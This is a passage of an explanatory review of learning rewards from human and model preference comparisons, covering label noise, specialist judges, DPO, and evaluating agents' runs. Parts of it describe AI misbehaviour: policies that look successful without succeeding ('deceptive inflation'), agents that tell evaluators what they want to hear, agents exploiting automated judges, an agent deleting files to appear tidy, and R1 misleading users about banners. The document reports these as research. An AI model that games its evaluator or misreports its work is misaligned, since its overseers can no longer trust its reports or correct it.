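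In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked two sets of human labels against the benchmark's known reward. The labels, for a simulated hand manipulating a pen, contradicted the reward on 60% of pairs in one set and 55% in the other. The researchers call these labels exceptionally noisy. When they added random errors to labels for a four-legged robot, both methods they tested performed worse as the error rate approached 50%.

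"Noise" may be the wrong word for the human answers, though, because they contradicted the reward on more than the 50% of pairs expected from random guessing. If the excess isn't due to chance, the labellers were applying some other standard, perhaps preferring a steady hand to one that moved the pen closer to its target. Adding random errors can't reproduce that kind of disagreement, and a filter can't correct it. Researchers would have to ask the labellers what they were judging, then decide whether the labellers' goal was better than the benchmark's.

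The assumption that people err mainly on similar clips may not always hold. *DAPPER* found that people who are allowed to call a pair indistinguishable are usually right when they do state a preference, even on very similar clips. Simulations that put the errors on similar pairs may therefore be more accurate for people who have to choose a clip than for people who can answer "equal".

### Are specialists better judges?

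Specialists cost more than crowd workers, so it matters how many non-specialist answers can replace one of theirs. Suppose a specialist is right 90% of the time and a non-specialist 75%. If five non-specialists answer the same question and err independently, their majority is also right about 90% of the time. But if none of them knows that a certain movement strains a patient's shoulder, they will probably all make the same mistake, and asking more people who don't know this won't help.

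How reliably people judge seems to depend at least as much on what they are judging as on who they are. *COMPASS* (2022) collected labels for videos of surgical training tasks. Crowd workers' labels were comparable to expert surgeons' for which tools and objects were touching or holding each other, but annotators agreed much less when naming the surgeon's gesture. *AlignDiff* (2023) found a similar pattern with a simulated walking robot. Three crowd workers compared 100 pairs of videos. They largely agreed on concrete qualities such as speed, for which they had detailed guidelines, but agreed less on which robot moved more like a human.

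Specialists have the same difficulty with abstract qualities. *Enhancing Clinician Decision-Making via Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Expert Fusion for Stroke Rehabilitation* (2026) measured how well clinicians agreed when rating patients' movements, using kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.75 for whole-task scores, but between 0.27 and 0.67 for different aspects of movement quality. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), physicians tagged clinical choices as promoting, violating or not affecting a value such as patient autonomy, and two physicians chose the same tag only 59% of the time. They mostly disagreed about whether a value was relevant.

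Apart from the video comparisons in *AlignDiff*, these four studies collected ratings or descriptions. None of them trained one policy on specialists' preferences and another on non-specialists', so they can't show how much a specialist's judgement improves the agent.

Another approach is to design the training so that a non-specialist's mistakes do little harm. Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, let remote crowd workers guide a robot by saying which of two states was closer to the goal. The algorithm uses these answers only to choose intermediate targets, and it picks at random among promising targets instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. The robot then learns from its own runs how to reach the states it actually reached, so a wrong answer may send it exploring in a useless direction but doesn't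 teach it a false goal.

### Averaging people who want different things

Suppose 60% of customers consider a jolt as bad as half a move, and the other 40% as bad as three moves. They compare the cobbled route, which has 6 moves and 4 jolts, with the paved one, which has 10 moves and no jolts. For the first group, the cobbled route is better by 2 points, so each customer chooses it 88% of the time. For the second group, it is worse by 8 points, so they almost never choose it.

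If the algorithm pools the answers, the cobbled route wins 53% of the comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fits this by treating a jolt as slightly less bad than one move, although nobody holds that view. A vehicle trained on this reward always takes the cobbled route. The majority gains 2 points per delivery and the minority loses 8, an average loss of 2 points per customer if a point means the same to everyone. The model treats the mixed answers as a single expert's hesitation, so its reward reflects how many answers favoured each route but not how much each group cared.

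Knowing who gave each answer would prevent this, because an algorithm could then fit a separate reward to each person, but one person rarely gives enough answers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) instead aims to learn a few representative rewards from users with different priorities. Its experiments used scripted users, each with their own weights on three qualities of a robot's movement, and altered 16% or 28% of their labels. This tests whether the method can separate different priorities from mistakes, but the results apply to real people only if their priorities also fit a weighted sum of known qualities.

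Disagreement may also explain why some methods look better with simulated answers. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses error-free labels generated by a program in its main experiments. It also tests its algorithms with crowd workers' labels, and then suggests that the algorithms may struggle to capture several conflicting sets of preferences at once.

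Someone still has to decide whose reward the vehicle should follow. Private deliveries can use a different reward for each customer, but bus passengers share one route, and no amount of data can determine how to weigh their interests.

### Rewarding what looks successful

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watching videos gave positive feedback to a simulated robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball but was only in front of it.

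Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem mathematically. The expert sees observations o instead of the true sequence of states s, and has a belief B(s | o) about what happened. The expert compares the returns they expect under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

Here G(s) is the true return. An algorithm that assumes the expert saw everything will learn G_obs instead, and the agent will maximise how good its behaviour looks to the expert. The analysis already assumes unlimited answers from the expert, so collecting more doesn't solve the problem.

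Suppose the cobbled route runs under a roof, so that the expert sees the vehicle enter and leave but not the jolts. With four jolts at 3 points each, the covered route is worth 50 − 6 − 12 = 32 points, while the open, paved route is worth 40. If the expert is 90% sure that the covered street is smooth, they expect the covered route to be worth 0.9 × 44 + 0.1 × 32 = 42.8 points, so the vehicle learns to take it and damages the parcels. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the policy looks better to the expert than the best policy does, and that the expert overestimates it by more than they overestimate the best policy. This can happen without any intent to deceive.

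An overly suspicious expert causes the opposite problem. Suppose the covered street is smooth, so the route is worth 44 points, but the expert thinks there is an even chance of jolts and expects only 38. The vehicle then learns to take the open route, giving up 4 points to avoid suspicion. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that if a given state always looks the same to the expert, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these two faults relative to a truly optimal policy that doesn't look best.

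An expert who knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average, but would also have little need to watch the clips. They would already know, for example, that this vehicle always gets jolted under the roof.

### Correcting for what the expert believed

If the expert's beliefs were known, an algorithm could treat their answer as a judgment of what they thought had happened. Praise for the robot hand would then count as praise for grasping. Lang and colleagues tried this on four small problems with a simulated software assistant. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the expert's beliefs found it in three of the four, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck.

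Luck mattered because the goal can remain ambiguous even when the algorithm knows the expert's beliefs perfectly. On the covered street, the algorithm can learn only the average, 42.8, from the expert's answers. A smooth trip worth 44 and a jolting one worth 32 give that average, but so do 43 and 41. The ambiguity disappears if the expert also compares jolts on open streets, because the algorithm can learn the penalty for a jolt there and apply it to the covered street. Lang and colleagues also prove that, when no ambiguity remains, small errors about the expert's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

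Lang and Forré acknowledge that specifying a probability for every possible sequence of states is unrealistic, so they describe beliefs by a list of features, such as how firmly the hand seems to hold the ball. They suggest that the internal representations of large pretrained models might supply these features, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) objects that modelling evaluators' beliefs requires known correct answers or measurable beliefs, which limits its use in open-ended tasks.

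Another idea is to ask the agent what happened, since it may have information that the expert lacks. But it is hard to train the agent to answer honestly. If the evaluator believes the hand is holding the ball and rewards the answer "yes", the agent learns to report what the evaluator believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable agent will give the answers the evaluator would accept instead of honest ones. Even an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training can end up with such an agent if they would make mistakes in other situations.

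### Showing the expert more

The most direct remedy is to give the expert better evidence. A second camera or a touch sensor might reveal the gap between the hand and the ball. In the stroke study, labels from two clinicians who reviewed recordings from several angles had an uncertainty of 0.147, where 0 would mean none. Dividing each movement into phases reduced this to 0.036. A model trained on the improved labels assessed patients more accurately than one trained on a single clinician's labels, but the study did not measure the behaviour of an agent.

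Full inspection often takes a lot of work, so one might combine a few well-informed answers with many quick ones. But one can't simply pool them, because experts prefer the covered route 94% of the time when they don't open the parcels and almost never when they do. If they open the parcels in one comparison out of ten, the covered route still wins 85% of the time. They would have to open them in nearly half of the comparisons to reverse the result. The answers that came from an inspection therefore have to be labeled, and the algorithm has to give them more weight.

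Extra sensors also help only with failures somebody anticipated. A touch sensor detects contact, for example, but a hand could press the ball against the table without grasping it.

### Can a model do the judging?

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can compare videos at little cost, but how well they do it varies greatly. Li and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an older open model, on balancing a pole on a cart and moving a ball into a goal with a robot arm. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) trained a judge for robot videos and checked it against human scores.

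| Judge | Task | Standard | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, smallest | Pole | True reward | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, largest | Pole | True reward | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, smallest | Ball | True reward | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, largest | Ball | True reward | 70% |
| *RoboAlign-R1*'s judge | Assorted robot videos | Human ranking | 88% |

The 88% comes from all 1,225 pairs of 50 model-generated videos. Interpreting it requires knowing how often two people agree on the same pairs. If they agree 88% of the time, the judge is as good as another person, but if they agree 98% of the time, it makes many avoidable mistakes.

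How well the agent learns depends on which comparisons the judge gets wrong as well as how many. With the smallest Qwen model as judge, the pole-balancing agent had a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random. The model mostly erred on similar images, where a wrong answer does less harm. The two larger models did worse than random errors at the same rate, but the researchers ran each of them only once. On the ball task, the arm didn't learn to score with any of the three models as judge.

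Newer systems judge whole videos rather than single images. *Robometer* (2026) trained a model to compare them, and on pairs of runs that differed in quality, it was 27% more accurate than a method that shows a general-purpose model only the last frame of each run. Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *R2S-Eval*, have a model describe each video's smoothness, progress and visible contact, then compare the descriptions without being told which policy produced each video. They report that the model's choices agree with people's, but they use those choices to rank finished policies, which is less demanding than using them for training. Models can also disagree with each other. When *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) had three models rate robot trajectories, even the two it selected for their higher agreement agreed only moderately.

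A model that judges from the same video as the expert also lacks any information the video leaves out. In the ball task, the goal sometimes almost hid the ball, and Li and colleagues note that a model may miss it just as a person would. A model has an advantage if it can also read sensor data, or if it processes every frame while the expert gets bored. It can then assist the expert, for example by describing each clip and pointing out a possible collision. Checking a specific claim, such as "the gripper never touched the ball", is easier for the expert than searching the whole video for errors. But a wrong claim could mislead many experts in the same way, and a majority vote can't correct a bias they share.

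Training an agent against any judge also rewards it for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues mention the concern that agents may learn to exploit errors in human judgement or influence the feedback they get. An automated judge can answer millions of queries, so an agent has far more chances to find behaviour that the judge wrongly prefers. High agreement with people on ordinary test videos doesn't rule this out, because training may produce videos unlike them. People therefore need to keep checking new behaviour during training, preferably with a camera view or sensor reading that the automated judge doesn't use.

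## How are pairs compared when the trajectory is text or a computer task?

People compare pieces of text to train a chatbot, and they may compare two finished programs to train a coding agent. The method is the same as for the delivery vehicle, but each comparison takes the expert much longer, and the expert often can't see how the agent reached its result.

### A response as a trajectory

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a reinforcement learning task. The prompt is the starting state, each token is an action, and the current state is all the text so far. Each action has only one possible result, which is the current text with the new token added. The response is a trajectory that ends with a special stop token, and both responses in a pair start from the same prompt.

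Regret and partial return therefore predict the same choices, as they do for complete deliveries from the same starting point. Most training also treats the whole response as a single action with one reward, so the gap between two responses is the same whether it is measured by their rewards or by how far each falls short of the best response. Kaufmann and colleagues add that an algorithm doesn't have to explore how the environment works, because each token's effect on the text is known in advance.

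The simplification is less natural in a conversation, where the user's next message depends on the response. Suppose a user asks for trains to Newport, which is the name of several towns. One response lists trains to one of them, while the other asks which Newport the user means. The first looks more complete, but the second may lead to a better conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that the developers of ChatGPT and other chatbots treated each response as a separate task without explaining why, although rewards normally accumulate over a conversation. The practice makes sense if annotators already consider how a response will affect the rest of the conversation. The learned score is then an advantage, and the chatbot can give the highest-scoring response each time.

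### How people compare responses

Annotators usually see the prompt with two responses side by side. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes two common scales. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early chatbot research used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one response. Training then reduced the eight grades to a choice between A and B.

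*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected 40,476 comparisons. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-grade scale from −3 to 3 that left out 0. They could also answer that neither response was valid, and they gave a reason in one or two sentences. The researchers kept the three grades closest to each other, averaged them and rounded the result. Grades of 1, 1 and −1 average 0.33, which rounds to 0, so a pair could end up as a tie even though nobody could choose one. The researchers didn't train reward models on these ties, and they dropped pairs on which even the three closest grades were more than 2 apart. The final agreement was high (a weighted kappa of 0.89), partly because they had already removed the largest disagreements.

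The same grade may mean different things to different groups of annotators. One company supplied the annotators for general, science and coding questions, and they mostly chose "better". Another company supplied the annotators for questions in languages other than English, and their combined grades clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality.

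Strong preferences also seem to be more stable than weak ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 judgements after three days. They preferred the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better". With so few repeats, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless tested their models only on the "much better" judgements.

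Some laboratories have annotators compare several responses at once. In the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that processes images and text, annotators did this on a five-grade scale after older reward models had suggested a ranking. The suggestion saves time, but annotators who accept it without checking only repeat that ranking.

Annotators also judge better when they can check facts. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), judgements based only on the conversation and the two responses raised a reward model's score by 0.4 points. When annotators could also use search engines and strong language models, the gain was 3.2 points. Some of that gain may come from the language models' judgement rather than the annotators'. NVIDIA allowed its annotators to search the internet but not to use language models.

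As with the Pong agent, people have to keep providing new labels. Lambert explains that training works best on responses from the current model or a closely related one, because each model makes its own kinds of mistakes. In Lambert's example, a small contract costs about $500,000 for new labels delivered in weekly batches over six weeks.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from a common training goal, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. For that goal, the reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of how much more likely the best policy makes it than the reference model does, plus a number that depends only on the prompt. Both responses share the prompt, so this number cancels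 out. The probability that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ for prompt x is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right]\right)}$$

Training adjusts the policy π to make the recorded answers likely. The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model.

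Suppose training has made the chosen response twice as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely. If β is 0.1, the predicted chance that the expert prefers the chosen response is only 53%. To reach 73%, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's has to grow to about 22,000 times its value before training. If both responses are 200 tokens long, it is enough for each chosen token to become 2.5% more likely and each rejected token 2.5% less likely.

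The method assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. It gives a pair the same weight whether the annotator called one response slightly better or much better, although some variants use this information. As in contrastive preference learning, only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities affects the loss, so both responses can become less likely during training.

Rafailov and colleagues show that the formula can also be interpreted token by token. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so training gives each token a share of the credit even though people judged only the whole response. But the derivation assumes that each token can lead to only one result, which is true while the model writes alone but not when a user replies or a web page fails to load.

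### Conversations with several turns

Most datasets avoid this problem by comparing only the last response. NVIDIA's annotators read conversations averaging 3.5 turns and compared two ways of continuing each one. Both responses follow the same conversation, but nobody judges whether the assistant went wrong earlier in it. *MUSIC* (2025) argues that a reward model learns little from such data about the quality of a whole conversation. Because human labels for whole conversations are expensive, it generates pairs of conversations that differ over several turns.

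*InterMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 32,459 sets of human annotations on conversations that mix text and images. Annotators rated each turn on four qualities, such as whether the text matched the image, and then the whole conversation on five others, such as whether the assistant had kept track of the context.

Models learned people's judgements of single turns better than their judgements of whole conversations. However, a model trained on whole conversations predicted judgements of turns better than a model trained on turns predicted judgements of whole conversations. Chen and colleagues think this is because people's overall preferences are more stable. AI annotators agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and much less often on whole conversations.

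Language models also played the user in these conversations. The annotators could judge whether the assistant seemed helpful, but there was no real user to say whether it had solved their problem.

### Comparing what an agent has made

An agent may work for hours on a program or a report, and few people would watch two such runs from beginning to end, so annotators usually compare the results instead. In *LH-Bench* (2026), annotators see two finished user interfaces next to a link to the original design, without knowing which agent built which.

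But a program that looks right may not work, so people have to use it to judge it. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,858 comparisons from people who had asked for a website and received two versions from unnamed models. They kept only votes from people who had used the sites for between one and ten minutes. For *GAMEGO* (2026), six hired experts played each computer-made game to the end before comparing it with another.

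Annotators comparing long reports may decide after reading only a few paragraphs. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) therefore instructs them to list what the question asks for, read each report in full without comparing them, and then reread the reports side by side. They choose one only after these steps, and they can't call a tie.

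A finished result can hide what the agent did. For example, a folder of photographs may look tidy because the agent deleted every file it couldn't open.

### Comparing steps and whole records

In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge single steps as well as whole runs. Each person submitted a task for two web-browsing agents, then saw the agents' answers, a written record of their steps and an animation of the screen. The person marked each step as correct or incorrect, explained what was wrong with the incorrect ones, and voted for one of the agents or a tie. A session took about 35 minutes, and the study yielded 109 usable votes.

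A vote on a whole run can miss an agent's faults. The agent that ranked highest in these votes used DeepSeek R1, the only one of the five models that couldn't process images. The marks on single steps showed that pop-up banners were a common problem. Anupam and colleagues then tested this separately and found that R1 consistently misled users about closing banners that it couldn't detect.

People marked each step against the goal that the agent had set for it, so an agent could do every step correctly and still pursue the wrong goals. A vote on the whole run is needed to catch that.

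To check the votes, Anupam and colleagues showed 25 of the tasks to new annotators, who took an average of 57 seconds per answer, while contractors who compared clips of simulated robots had taken three to five seconds. Most of the new annotators agreed with the original vote on 63% of the tasks. Without ties, the majority agreed with the original vote every time, and individual annotators agreed with each other 83% of the time. People mostly disagreed about whether the difference was large enough to matter, not about which agent was better.

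*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a similar platform for agents that operate a whole desktop. The judge sees the task and the replay and result of each run, and can choose a run, call a tie, reject both or abstain. The option to reject both distinguishes two equally bad runs from two equally good ones, which would otherwise both count as ties.

Comparing whole records can also reveal meaningless differences. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026) tests for this by treating two runs by the same model as if they came from different models. A sound method should not find either "model" better.

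Sometimes the better run depends on the user. For *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026), people did the same phone tasks twice, once as a user who prioritizes privacy and once as one who prioritizes convenience. This produced 302 trajectories with about 8,200 annotated steps. Each pair shows which run suits which user, but a person has to perform every task, whereas comparison normally only requires people to judge runs.

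### Where automatic checks have taken over

If a program can check the answer, people don't have to compare responses. Lambert traces the shift from comparisons to such checks through published training recipes. InstructGPT, OpenAI's model from 2022, relied on a reward model trained on comparisons for 33,000 prompts. In 2024, Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs and then a short stage of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. In 2025, DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning relied mainly on such checks and used reward models for general preferences only in the last stage.

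Automatic checks can also produce preference pairs. In mathematics, a correct solution can be the chosen response and an incorrect one the rejected response. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) builds pairs of runs by agents that use software tools. About 70% of its data comes from ordinary runs, and the rest contains deliberate changes or errors. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* warns that such errors may teach a reward model to recognise edited responses instead of bad ones.

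Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, whose pace and originality a program can't easily verify. They also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data in 2025, even though they had the strongest models. Lambert notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of their preference data now comes from people rather than AI.

Chi and colleagues used human comparisons to train a model to build websites. They trained a reward model on 20,160 human votes and on recordings of each site in use. To save money during reinforcement learning, a program that clicked at random made these recordings. With the recordings, 11.5% of sites failed to build, compared with 18.7% when the reward model saw only the code. The model also wrote 36% less code. Among sites that worked, its win rate against the untrained model rose by 6.7 percentage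 points, but an automatic judge made those comparisons, so it is less certain that people would notice the improvement.

Seeing or using the product can also help model judges. When Gemini 3 Flash saw only the code, it agreed with the human voters 65.6% of the time. A screenshot raised this to 67.6%, and a record of another agent using the site raised it to 69.1%. A second model, GPT 5.6 Luna, did not improve significantly with either. In a separate test on computer games, judges recognised 71% of broken features when they could play the game and 63% when they could only read the code.

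A model judge is least able to replace people when which response is better depends on what a particular user wants. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of responses to their own past questions. Only one response in each pair used stored information about the person.

| Instruction to the chatbot | Preferred the response with memory | Preferred the one without | About the same |
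|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Use memories where relevant | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

Even with access to the same memories, a language model judge agreed with people's clear preferences only 60% of the time. The automatic judges chose the personalised response much more often than the users did. A model trained on users' comparisons agreed 73% of the time with people whose comparisons weren't in its training data.
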